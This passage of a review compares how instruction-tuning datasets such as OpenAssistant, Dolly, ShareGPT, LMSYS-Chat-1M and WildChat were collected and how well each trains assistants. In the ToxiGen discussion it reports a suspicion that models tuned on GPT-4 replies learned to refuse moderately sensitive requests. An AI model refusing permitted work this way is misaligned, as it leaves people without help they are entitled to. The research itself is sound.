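Software tracked each tree and decided which tasks to assign next. Three volunteers first reviewed the initial prompt, because all later work on the tree depended on it. A prompt that passed could wait in a lottery before the software selected it for growth. Volunteers then added replies, labelled them and ranked them until the tree was complete. To help catch problems, the software halted a tree if more than 25 people skipped replying to one of its messages, and deleted any reply that received more than four red flags.

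The counts from 5 November 2023, the last day covered by the second release, show how many trees were in each state:

| State | Meaning | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| Initial prompt review | Volunteers are checking the prompt | 4,319 |
| Prompt lottery | The prompt is waiting for its first reply | 44,550 |
| Growing | Volunteers are adding and labelling messages | 3,102 |
| Ranking | Volunteers are comparing replies | 20 |
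| Ready for export | The tree is finished | 13,854 |
| Aborted as low grade | Growth stopped because the messages were poor | 1,708 |
| Halted by moderator | A moderator or an automatic rule stopped the tree | 3,089 |

Of the 66,497 trees in the first release, 10,968 were complete and 52,159 consisted of a single prompt in the lottery. Almost a third of all the messages in that release were prompts that nobody had answered. OpenAI had been short of prompts, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote them faster than anyone could answer them. These prompts were easier to get partly because they came from what volunteers thought of asking rather than what customers needed.

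### Merging the rankings

At least three people had to rank each set of replies, and they often disagreed. Kilcher and colleagues combined their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule also known as ranked pairs. For every pair of replies, the method counts how many people ranked one above the other. It then accepts these preferences from strongest to weakest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. The accepted preferences give the final order.

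Suppose seven people rank replies A, B and C. Three choose the order A, B, C; two choose B, C, A; and two choose C, A, B. A then beats B by five votes to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three. These majorities form a loop, so no order can satisfy all three. The method accepts A over B and B over C, then skips C over A, the narrowest majority, because it would close the loop. The final order is A, B, C.

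Under the listed settings, three people rank two replies, so the method amounts to a simple majority vote. The more elaborate rule matters only when a message has three or more replies, which could happen because the settings changed during the project.

The people who ranked replies in OpenAssistant usually hadn't written the prompts. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which presents a platform for community-run evaluation, points out that a rater can prefer a reply that is useless to the person who submitted the request. OpenAssistant's prompt writers may also have had no real need for an answer.

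The rankings also compared human-written replies, whereas OpenAI's contractors had ranked a model's replies. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this difference partly explains why reinforcement learning helped their models less than it had helped InstructGPT. The explanation is plausible, since preference training works best on a model's own replies, but the team had not yet tested it by ranking their own models' replies on a large scale. Their reinforcement-learned version of LLaMA 30B beat the supervised version on two sets of benchmarks and did worse on two others. On HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 0.15, compared with 0.20 for the supervised version.

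### Points, moderators and pasted text

The website rewarded volunteers with points, levels and leaderboards, and gave more points for harder tasks. Writers received many of the points for a reply later, if others ranked it highly and did not mark it as spam, and they could lose points if others voted it down. This gave them a reason to focus on the quality of their replies as well as the number.

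Moderators had their own leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most negative labels, reports and down-votes. It helped a small team find troublemakers among thousands of contributors. Moderators could delete a single message or everything a user had written. Deleting a message also removed the replies below it, even good ones, since they made no sense without it.

ChatGPT was already popular when collection began, so volunteers could have pasted its answers into the reply box. The guidelines prohibited this, and the team banned users it caught doing so. The team also searched for phrases such as "as a large language model" and removed messages containing them. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures cannot have found every copied answer. A volunteer who deleted such a phrase before posting would have passed the search.

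The project itself marked 8,576 messages, about 5 per cent of the first release, as synthetic. One such message in the second release came from one of OpenAssistant's own early models. Developers can leave out the marked messages, but text that volunteers secretly copied has no such marker. *ReSURE* (2025), which presents a training method for multi-turn dialogue, describes the corpus as "totally generated and annotated by human". This is true of the corpus's design and most of its messages, but not all of them.

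### Who the volunteers were

The 152,867 messages not marked as synthetic average about 11 per volunteer, but a small number of heavy contributors wrote a significant part of the corpus. It therefore reflects their interests and opinions more than those of the thousands who wrote a message or two. Publicity also affected who contributed. New volunteers arrived in waves when videos about the project appeared on YouTube, and after prominent figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning promoted the website, Spanish became the second most common language.

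Kilcher and colleagues state that 89.1 per cent of the annotators identified as male and that their median age was 26. These figures come from a survey with 270 respondents, about 2 per cent of the volunteers, although the wording suggests that they describe all of them. The team announced the survey on the project's Discord chat server and expected active contributors to be more likely to answer. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the typical volunteer, but they may be a better guide to who wrote the corpus, because active contributors wrote more of it.

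In the same survey, more than 95 per cent of respondents were glad to have contributed, although only 62 per cent found the tasks enjoyable and 41 per cent found them repetitive. For 111 of the 270 respondents, it was their first contribution to a community project. People who had already lost interest were unlikely to be on Discord to answer, so satisfaction among all volunteers was probably lower.

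### Why collection stopped

On 24 October 2023, Yannic Kilcher, one of the project's founders, announced in a video that OpenAssistant was complete. According to Willison's summary of the video, *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the team counted the project as a success because others were already training models on the data, but admitted that they could no longer justify the work of running the infrastructure and moderation teams. LAION, the non-profit behind the project, has since posted a notice on its website that Open Assistant has concluded.

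In *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page, a user called JuliaBonita blamed poor leadership and a lack of communication. Someone who appears to have been a team member replied that all the founders had other obligations, such as jobs and companies, and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to contribute or take over the management. Another participant pointed out that such a project is expensive and difficult to fund. Thousands of people could each give an hour, but the project also needed a few who would maintain a website and supervise moderators for years.

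In an interview for the Super Data Science Podcast's *OpenAssistant* (2023), Kilcher said that enthusiasm had also faded since the early months, which he called "a really special time" when there was momentum to gather such a dataset. He regarded the data as the project's main success, because by then anyone could train a model.

The second release, which includes everything up to 5 November 2023, supports his point about momentum. It has 13,854 finished trees with 135,174 messages, compared with 10,968 trees and 92,365 messages in the first. Almost seven more months of collection added only about a quarter to the number of finished trees. Including unfinished trees, the corpus grew to 208,584 messages. The number of prompts waiting in the lottery fell by more than 7,000, but 3,102 trees were still growing when collection ended. A separate file contains 19,296 messages that moderators had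 deleted or reviewers had rejected.

### Employees instead of volunteers

In early 2023, employees of Databricks, a data and software company, wrote more than 15,000 pairs of prompts and replies. The company used them to train a model called Dolly, then published the pairs for any use, including commercial use. According to Search Engine Journal, Databricks ran a contest to encourage contributions and wanted a dataset with no ties to ChatGPT or any other source with a restrictive licence.

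The employees wrote prompts and replies in eight categories. Seven came from the InstructGPT paper, including brainstorming, classification and summarisation, and the eighth was free-form. They could consult Wikipedia but no other website. The company later also let them answer colleagues' questions, which they had to rephrase. They had to choose only questions they could reasonably expect to answer correctly, a rule that should have improved accuracy but also steered the dataset towards what employees of a technology company already knew.

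In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), Ali Ghodsi, the company's chief executive, acknowledged this kind of bias. Close to 5,000 employees in 40 countries had contributed, but most were men, and there were "very few doctors, very few musicians". They wrote only about three pairs each, and the company did not depend on publicity to find them. Each conversation in Dolly is a single exchange, though, with no follow-up questions. It also has no competing replies to rank, so it cannot be used directly as preference data.

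### Recording conversations that people already have

In logged corpora, a chatbot writes the replies, which avoids the shortage of human ones. Users get an answer within seconds, often free from a model they would otherwise have to pay for, and the collector gets prompts that people wanted answered. The three best-known logged corpora came from quite different situations.

ShareGPT was a website where ChatGPT users could publish their conversations. Other people downloaded these conversations in bulk through an interface that has since closed. Several versions of the dataset circulate under the same name. The version that *ReSURE* describes has about 90,000 conversations, while the one that Suh and Chang (2026) used in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* has about 77,000 records. Users had talked to ChatGPT for their own purposes but shared only the conversations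 they thought worth showing to others, so failed or private exchanges are probably rare.

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations between about 210,000 users and 25 models, recorded between April and August 2023. The users visited either Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, or a free demonstration of Vicuna. They could talk to a single model, compare two of their choice, or compare two anonymous ones chosen at random. The dataset doesn't include the users' votes on which model was better. The researchers published those separately.

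For WildChat-1M, researchers offered free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through a public chatbot. Users first had to agree to let the researchers record and share what they wrote. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected about a million conversations with 204,736 users. Users came for free access to OpenAI's models, so the conversations include their everyday requests.

The following table compares these corpora with OpenAssistant and Dolly:

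| Corpus | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the replies | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, second release | Volunteers | Volunteers, plus some marked model text | 13,854 finished trees |
| Dolly | Employees | Employees | About 15,000 pairs |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | About 90,000 conversations |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to two free websites | 25 models | 1 million conversations |
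| WildChat-1M | Users of a free chatbot | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | About 1 million conversations |

Labels often don't distinguish datasets with human replies from those with only human prompts. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) classifies Dolly, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT as "human generated", which is reasonable in a survey of prompts but misleading for anyone who wants human replies. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of instructions and responses separately, which makes it clear that only the prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are human.

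Even the prompts in a log are not always a user's own words, because people paste templates from the internet. They also send the same text repeatedly, so a log can contain far fewer different requests than conversations. When Suh and Chang removed repeats, template openings and texts that also appeared in other datasets, the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M shrank from 766,545 conversations to 415,087.

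How researchers collect conversations also affects the prompts. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to identify which of seven datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53.3 per cent of the time, against 14.3 per cent for guessing. HH-RLHF was the easiest dataset to recognise. Anthropic collected it from crowdworkers in 2022, asking some to hold helpful conversations and others to provoke harmful replies. These instructions probably made their messages distinctive, although HH-RLHF is also the oldest of the seven and used earlier models.

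OpenAssistant was not in that comparison, but other evidence suggests that its invented prompts were fairly realistic, at least in vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues compared word frequencies in seven sets of prompts, including Dolly and Self-Instruct, and found that OpenAssistant and ShareGPT were the most similar pair. However, word frequencies cannot show whether volunteers asked for the same things as real users or pursued a problem in the same way over several turns.

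### Volunteer efforts in 2025 and 2026

Public collection continued after OpenAssistant closed, but volunteers now do less of the writing. In the three projects below, people supply prompts and models write the replies. Chatbot Arena released 135,634 votes with their conversations from April to July 2025. WildChat continued to record conversations until July 2025, and its larger public version has about 3.2 million. The French government runs the third project, which *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

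A visitor to compar:IA types any prompt and sees replies from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, react to individual messages and vote for the better model, after which the website reveals the models' names. Between October 2024 and 7 February 2026, the website collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. About 89 per cent of the material is in French, and less than 6 per cent of the prompts came from the website's optional suggestions. Participants receive no pay, points or badges. They don't need an account and only have to tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data.

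This design removes two of OpenAssistant's difficulties. Prompts don't have to wait for a volunteer to answer them, and the person who asks the question is also the one who votes. The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate provide the money and staff to run the website, so the project does not rely on founders working in their spare time. The project also recruits through schools and training programmes, though students who visit as part of a lesson are volunteers only in a loose sense. PIX, a national platform for digital skills, has added compar:IA to its course on AI, and the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026.

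Termignon and colleagues believe that their users, like OpenAssistant's, are more interested in technology than the general public is. They can't measure this because the website doesn't ask for personal details. They also suspect that people often come to test the models and write shorter, simpler prompts than they would for a real task. Because the project may publish any prompt, visitors have good reason not to submit confidential work, so law, health care and office administration are probably under-represented.

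## Which data trains the better assistant?

In 2023, OpenAssistant's conversations trained much better chatbots than the data from Self-Instruct or Alpaca, but those comparisons changed both the prompts and the replies. Later experiments changed only one at a time. In open-ended chat, human prompts have a modest advantage over machine-written ones. It matters more who writes the replies, and models now write better training replies than people do in mathematics and programming.

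### The comparisons of 2023

Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, introduced a cheap way to train large models. They compressed the base model's weights to four bits each, left them fixed and trained a small set of added weights. The savings let them train the same base models on eight instruction datasets. GPT-4 then read each model's replies to 80 prompts alongside ChatGPT's and scored both out of ten. A model's chat score is its result as a percentage of ChatGPT's. These are the scores for LLaMA 13B, with its accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test:

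| Training data | Prompts | Replies | Chat score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Volunteers | 90.4 | 46.4 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | 69.4 | 47.8 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's models | 62.5 | 44.6 |
| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 60.5 | 48.1 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| Flan V2 | Academic tasks | Academic tasks | 47.0 | 51.4 |
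| No tuning | | | | 46.9 |

OpenAssistant's 21-point lead over Alpaca in chat far exceeds the margin of error, which is about four or five points. The datasets rank quite differently on MMLU. Flan V2 has the best MMLU score and the worst chat score, while training on OpenAssistant leaves the model's knowledge about the same. Only Self-Instruct does badly on both tests. HH-RLHF, whose prompts came from people, scores below Alpaca in chat, so human prompts alone did not guarantee a good result.

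Dettmers and colleagues concluded that the quality of a dataset matters far more than its size, because training on about 9,000 examples from OpenAssistant gave better chat performance than training on 450,000 from Flan V2. But they kept only the reply that volunteers had ranked highest at each point in a conversation tree, so the result reflects the ranking as well as the writing. GPT-4, which judged the models' replies, gave higher scores to whichever came first, a bias the team corrected by averaging over both orders. It also agreed only weakly with human raters on individual prompts. In a tournament of eight systems, the human raters put the smallest model trained on OpenAssistant third, while GPT-4 put it last.

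The *Camels* comparison used the same base model but a different test, AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares each reply with one from text-davinci-003. Wang and colleagues reported these win rates:

| Training data | Who wrote the replies | Average reply, in tokens | Wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29 | 5.0 |
| Dolly | Employees | 91 | 13.7 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 65 | 21.9 |
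| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 213 | 58.1 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | Mainly ChatGPT | 358 | 70.5 |

OpenAssistant again did far better than Self-Instruct and Alpaca, but the two datasets with replies from newer OpenAI models did better still. Dolly did poorly even though employees wrote all of it, so human authorship alone cannot explain OpenAssistant's success. The judge's preference for long replies fits the ranking better, since a model's win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in its replies.

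The test prompts may have helped OpenAssistant a little, since 188 of the 805 came from its own evaluation set. But 252 came from the Self-Instruct evaluation, and the model trained on Self-Instruct still won only 5 per cent of its comparisons.

The other five tests in *Camels* cover knowledge, reasoning, languages and programming. LLaMA 13B averaged 33.6 on them before any tuning, 32.6 after training on OpenAssistant and 32.5 after training on GPT4-Alpaca. Both datasets made the model much better at conversation, but neither raised its average on these five tests.

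Wang and colleagues also trained the model on two mixtures. The human mixture combined OpenAssistant and Dolly with two academic collections, and averaged 39.2 over all six tests. The second mixture added GPT4-Alpaca, ShareGPT and a set of programming tasks, and averaged 45.2. This difference does not show that machine-written data is better, because the second mixture had nearly twice as many examples and ShareGPT's prompts came from people. About 80 per cent of the human mixture was academic material, which explains why the model trained on it won only 35.0 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 58.1 per cent for OpenAssistant alone.

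On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 gave a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the second mixture a win rate of 48.6 per cent, against 43.4 per cent for a 65-billion-parameter model trained on the human one. But when eighteen researchers and students rated replies to 332 prompts, they found the larger model's replies acceptable more often, meaning that the replies answered the request without significant errors or repetition. The larger model was therefore more reliable, despite its lower win rate.

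### Two causes in one score

A dataset's score depends on its prompts and its replies. Write $S(p, r)$ for the score of a model trained on prompts from source $p$ and replies from source $r$, where each source is either human ($h$) or machine ($m$). The difference between a fully human dataset and a fully machine-written one then splits into two parts:

$$S(h,h) - S(m,m) = \underbrace{\big[S(h,h) - S(h,m)\big]}_{\text{effect of the replies}} + \underbrace{\big[S(h,m) - S(m,m)\big]}_{\text{effect of the prompts}}$$

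Comparing OpenAssistant with Alpaca shows only the combined effect of prompts and replies. The same difference could come from better prompts, better replies, or a large advantage in one that outweighs a disadvantage in the other. To separate the two effects, an experiment must also include data in which a model answers human prompts. The result also depends on which model writes the data, because models differ greatly in ability.

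One comparison in the *Camels* results isolates the effect of the replies. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca use the same 52,002 instructions, but text-davinci-003 wrote the replies for Alpaca and GPT-4 wrote them for GPT4-Alpaca. The win rate rose from 21.9 per cent with Alpaca to 63.1 per cent with GPT4-Alpaca, a gain of 41 points that must come from the replies. This gain is larger than the 36-point gap between Alpaca and OpenAssistant.

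Longer replies probably account for part of the gain, since GPT-4's were two and a half times as long and the judge favours length. But the model trained on GPT4-Alpaca also did better on ToxiGen, where length should matter less. When given ToxiGen's prompts, which are designed to elicit hateful text about different groups, it produced toxic text 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for the model trained on Alpaca. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained on such data learn to refuse anything even moderately sensitive, so some of this improvement may be overcaution. The difference was even larger between the two human-written datasets, with 78.9 per cent for Dolly and 5.2 per cent for OpenAssistant.

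### Changing only the prompts

Ma and colleagues tested whether human prompts are still useful when a strong model writes the replies. They took the first user message from each conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of conversations from two free chatbot websites. After they removed conversations flagged as toxic and then duplicates, 453,889 prompts remained. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B Instruct and Gemma 2 27B IT, each answered every prompt.

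They compared the results with Magpie, whose prompts are machine-written. Two of the Magpie datasets came from the same two models, so Ma and colleagues could hold the writer of the replies constant. They also cut their own datasets to the same size as Magpie's and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each. Their test was MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's replies from 1 to 10 over 80 short conversations:

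| Model that wrote the replies | Examples | Human prompts | Magpie prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B IT | 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 |

In the formula, the effect of the prompts was 0.59 points with one teacher and 0.68 with the other. Ma and colleagues conclude that human-written instructions remain useful.

In the same study, the replies mattered more than the source of the prompts. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the logged prompts with the chatbots' original replies from 2023, it scored 4.10. Choosing the best reply when a prompt had several raised the score only to 4.15. New replies from Llama 3.1 405B Instruct raised it to 6.82, a gain of about 2.7 points, roughly four times the advantage of human prompts over Magpie's.

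### How far the result reaches

To reduce their data to size for the matched comparison, Ma and colleagues had a model score the replies and kept the examples with the highest scores, about 11 per cent of the set with Llama replies and 44 per cent of the set with Gemma replies. This weakens the comparison because the selection may have favoured requests that models answer well, although Magpie's Gemma data had gone through a similar filter. In a third comparison, with 300,000 examples each, the advantage of human prompts shrank to 0.14 points (6.54 against 6.40 for Magpie), even though their replies came from a stronger model, the 405-billion-parameter Llama, while the 70-billion-parameter version wrote the Magpie data.

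That version of Magpie may have done well because it includes conversations of several turns, whereas Ma and colleagues trained on single exchanges. They used it as the rival for all four of their base models:

| Base model | Human prompts, Llama 405B replies | Multi-turn Magpie, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.82 | 6.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.79 | 6.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.10 | 5.61 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 6.49 | 6.85 |

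Human prompts gave better results than Magpie with three base models and worse results with OLMo 2. OLMo 2 scored higher with human prompts in the first turn (7.50 to 7.16) but lower in the second (5.39 to 6.50), which supports the explanation that it lacked training on follow-up questions. The other three models also lacked this training, yet they scored higher in the second turn than the versions trained on Magpie. The effect of a dataset therefore depends partly on the base model, and Ma and colleagues ran the fully matched comparison on only one base model.

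MT-Bench may also favor models trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts. The LMSYS research group created the benchmark and published the dataset, so both may reflect similar ideas of what people ask a chatbot. Some visitors to a website for comparing models probably typed in known test questions, which a filter for toxicity and duplicates does not remove. Feuer and Hegde (2025) chose WildChat, a rival conversation log, for the experiments in *WILDCHAT-50M* partly because it overlaps relatively little with common test sets. Repeating the matched comparison with WildChat prompts and a different benchmark would show how much of the advantage depends on these two choices.

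Even if the advantage is real, it applies to logged prompts. Visitors to Chatbot Arena typed requests to a working chatbot, while OpenAssistant's volunteers invented prompts for a dataset. Ma and colleagues regard OpenAssistant and Dolly as simulations that leave a gap between the data and real needs, but they did not have their teacher models answer prompts from either. Their result supports logging users' prompts but provides little evidence about asking volunteers to write them.

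In mathematics, programming and science, the advantage of human prompts may disappear. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared 62 sources of questions for a dataset to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The sources included human forums and competitions, as well as questions that a model invented or derived from existing text. Guha and colleagues prepared 31,600 examples from each source, had DeepSeek-R1 write every answer, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set.

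Guha and colleagues found no clear pattern by type of source. In mathematics, the best machine-written questions led to an average score of 58.8 and the best human-written ones to 58.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Human-written questions gave the best results in programming, while questions that a model had extracted from chemistry textbooks gave the best results in science. The choice of source still mattered a great deal, since the worst mathematics source led to a score of only 38.6. These results do not contradict Ma and colleagues' finding about general chat, because Guha and colleagues trained a model that could already follow instructions and tested it on questions with right answers. Problems may be equally useful for training whether a person or a model writes them, but model-written instructions may not reflect the variety of things people want from a chatbot as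 well as human-written ones do.

### Translated prompts and Japanese knowledge

Most logged prompts are in English, so Ma and colleagues also tested whether translation could produce training data in another language. They used the translation service DeepL to put their English prompts into Japanese, had the same two teachers reply in Japanese, and trained five base models on the results. On a Japanese version of MT-Bench, the models trained with Gemma's replies scored between 5.38 and 6.49. The same base models scored only 3.71 to 4.53 after training on Ja-Self-Instruct, a Japanese dataset that GPT-4 wrote. For four of the five base models, the new version also beat the official tuned version.

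This comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompts, because Ja-Self-Instruct was about a ninth of the size and had a different teacher model. The two new datasets share their prompts and differ only in the replies. Gemma scored only about 0.3 points higher than Llama on the Japanese test, but models trained on Gemma's replies scored between 0.6 and 1.35 points higher than those trained on Llama's.

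Instruction tuning did little to improve knowledge of Japan. Ma and colleagues compared plain Llama 3.1 8B with Swallow, a version given further next-token training on a large body of Japanese text. Swallow did clearly better on Japanese academic tests, whereas instruction tuning hardly changed plain Llama's scores. On MT-Bench, tuning was enough for writing, role play and science, but the gain in the humanities, which included Japanese history, finance and social manners, came from the additional text.

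Ma and colleagues infer that instruction tuning teaches a model to respond in a language but not to know its culture. But their prompts came from users of English-language chatbots, and translating them with DeepL left the topics unchanged. The experiment therefore cannot show whether prompts by Japanese speakers would have drawn more local knowledge into the training data. A teacher model that lacks such knowledge could not supply it, so the replies to those prompts would have to come from people or a better-informed model.

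### Changing only the replies

Feuer and Hegde did the opposite experiment on a large scale. They kept the human side of WildChat and had more than 50 open-weight models write new replies. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 250,000 conversations from each of six of these models. Since the prompts were the same every time, any difference between the students came from the replies. The AlpacaEval 2 scores include a correction for length:

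| Model that wrote the replies | Parameters | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 72 billion | 41.00 | 6.86 | 0.30 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 52 billion | 25.14 | 6.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 24.91 | 6.23 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 21.12 | 6.26 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 7 billion | 17.26 | 6.03 | 0.30 |
| Command R+ | 104 billion | 13.44 | 6.05 | 0.32 |

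Students of the best teacher had three times the win rate of students of the worst, which was the largest teacher. A teacher's own performance predicted its students' results no better than its size did. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B were nearly tied on AlpacaEval's public ranking, yet their students were 16 points apart. Similarly, in *OpenThoughts*, QwQ-32B taught reasoning better than DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring lower itself.

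Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test, hardly changed with the teacher. To find out what the students had picked up, Feuer and Hegde counted headings, bold text and other formatting in replies to 80 MT-Bench turns. On average, Qwen's student used each element about 0.9 times as often as Qwen, and Llama's student about 1.05 times as often as Llama. The two students' use of formatting differed by a factor of 2.6. The judge used words such as "comprehensive" and "detailed" more often when commenting on Qwen's student, and "lacks" and "misleading" more often when commenting on Llama's.

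A student can therefore score well by copying a presentation style that the judge rates highly. Feuer and Hegde also compared Llama 3.3 70B itself with Qwen's student, and Llama won. In five of the 80 turns, replacing Llama's student with Llama reversed the judge's verdict, and in four of those the judge gave factual accuracy as a main reason. Training had passed on Qwen's presentation but not Llama's advantage in accuracy.

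Mixing replies from several teachers brought no benefit, since the combined data performed almost exactly like the average of its parts. Feuer and Hegde conclude that a project should look for the best replies instead of the most varied ones. Their conversations come from WildChat, whose users wrote their follow-up messages after reading ChatGPT's replies. Whichever teacher's replies replace those, a follow-up may refer to something that is no longer there.

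### WildChat and Magpie in 2026

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HSS-Synth*, compared WildChat, Magpie and twelve other datasets with one they had built for the humanities and social sciences. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on up to 230,000 examples from each and averaged the results of 16 benchmarks. The following table has six of the datasets, with the average and two of its components:

| Training data | Prompts | Replies | Writing | World knowledge | Average |
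|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | | | 31.95 | 77.07 | 50.73 |
| Evol-Instruct | ChatGPT, from older prompts | ChatGPT | 29.38 | 77.28 | 50.96 |
| WildChat | Users | ChatGPT | 32.37 | 77.01 | 51.66 |
| SynthQuestions | Models, from human examples | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 40.55 | 77.01 | 53.36 |
| Magpie | Models | Several models | 42.59 | 77.50 | 54.59 |
| WebR-Pro | Model, from web pages | GPT-4o mini | 49.50 | 77.09 | 55.49 |
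| HSS-Synth | Model, from web pages | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.01 | 76.81 | 57.84 |

Peng and colleagues list WildChat as "human-crafted", but people wrote only its prompts. ChatGPT wrote the replies in 2023 and 2024, and newer models wrote the replies in most of the datasets that scored higher, so WildChat's lower score is not clear evidence against human data. The closest match is Evol-Instruct, whose replies also came from ChatGPT. WildChat scored 0.7 points higher than Evol-Instruct overall and about 9 points higher on tests of emotional understanding. This is consistent with a small advantage for human prompts, although the datasets may differ in size and in which versions of ChatGPT wrote their replies.

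WildChat's rank can change when its prompts are given new replies. Feuer and Hegde paired about 247,000 WildChat prompts with replies from Qwen2.5-72B and added about 120,000 examples in general knowledge and algebra. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on average across nine benchmarks after training on this mixture than after training on a Magpie dataset. The added examples make this an imperfect test of the prompts, but it shows that the 2026 ranking is weak evidence of the prompts' quality.

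World knowledge scores stayed within a point of the untuned model's for every dataset in the table, while writing scores ranged from 29 to 60. HSS-Synth led in writing partly because its makers selected texts for tone, depth and literary quality. The official tuned version of Qwen3-8B still had a higher average, 60.70, than any model tuned on these datasets.

### When people write the replies

None of the experiments since 2023 described so far included human replies. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, did include them, in mathematics and programming. For each problem they took the human-written solution from the original dataset and sampled 64 solutions from Gemma 2 27B IT. From those they selected one that reached the right answer and one that reached a wrong answer. They then trained small base models on each kind of solution. The table gives the best accuracy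 that each model reached, in per cent:

| Solutions used for training | GSM8K, Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | MATH, Gemma 2 2B | MBPP, Gemma 2 2B | MBPP, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 | 39 | 17 | 22 | 28 |
| Model, right answer | 38 | 58 | 23 | 29 | 47 |
| Model, wrong answer | 40 | 59 | 19 | 26 | 45 |
| Human, paraphrased by the model | | | 20 | 28 | 46 |

GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH competition problems, and MBPP short programming tasks. Training on the human solutions produced the worst model in every column, worse even than training on the model's wrong solutions. The training sets were small, with 594 examples for GSM8K and 354 for MBPP, but the order is the same across three tests and three model families.

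Chandra and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that many wrong solutions are mostly right. They examined ten of Gemma's wrong solutions, and six had only minor errors. Four of ten solutions with the right answer had seriously flawed reasoning, so a correct final answer is an unreliable sign of a correct solution.

Their other explanation is that human writing is further from what the student would have written itself. A common measure of this distance is perplexity, which for a reply $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is

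$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average training loss per token, so it is low for text to which the model gives a high probability. If the model gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the perplexity is about 2.15. This means that the model's average uncertainty per token was equivalent to a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

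Gemma 2 2B started training on MATH with a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 to 0.58 on the model-written ones. The paraphrasing experiment tested whether this difference matters. Gemma 2 27B reworded the human solutions under instructions to keep them correct and add no details, and students trained on the reworded solutions improved. The larger student, Gemma 2 9B, rose from 30 to 37 per cent accuracy on MATH, above the 34 per cent it reached with correct model-written solutions. The human reasoning was still valuable, but the students learned more from it when a model had reworded it.

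But closeness cannot be the whole explanation. When Chandra and colleagues filled the solutions with invented formulas and false steps, the starting loss stayed low, at 0.59, but accuracy fell to 8 per cent. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires an exact sequence of calculations, training on correct solutions led to about twice the accuracy of training on wrong ones. The paraphrases also reduced perplexity on MATH only from 4.00 to 3.87, which seems too small a change to explain the whole improvement. They may also have helped in another way, such as by making steps more explicit without adding new ones.

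*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) supports the connection with perplexity through a broader set of experiments. It covers 1,070 trained models, many trained on 1,000-example samples from ten datasets. The lower a dataset's perplexity under the base model, the more the model tended to improve, and perplexity predicted improvement better than how similar the training data and the test were in topic. LIMA, a carefully curated set of mostly human-written answers, did not beat Alpaca or UltraChat, whose replies came from OpenAI's models. The datasets also differed in subject and length, so the correlation does not prove that low perplexity caused the gains.

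Whether model-written replies make better training data depends on the task. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) compares original answers with replies from GPT-4 and Claude as training data for a Mistral model. The model solved 44.3 per cent of GSM8K problems after training on human solutions, 61.7 per cent after training on GPT-4's and 58.1 per cent after training on Claude's. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, it scored 77.2 per cent after training on the correct choice alone and 66.2 per cent after training on GPT-4's replies. Training on written explanations can apparently lower scores when a test only requires a choice.

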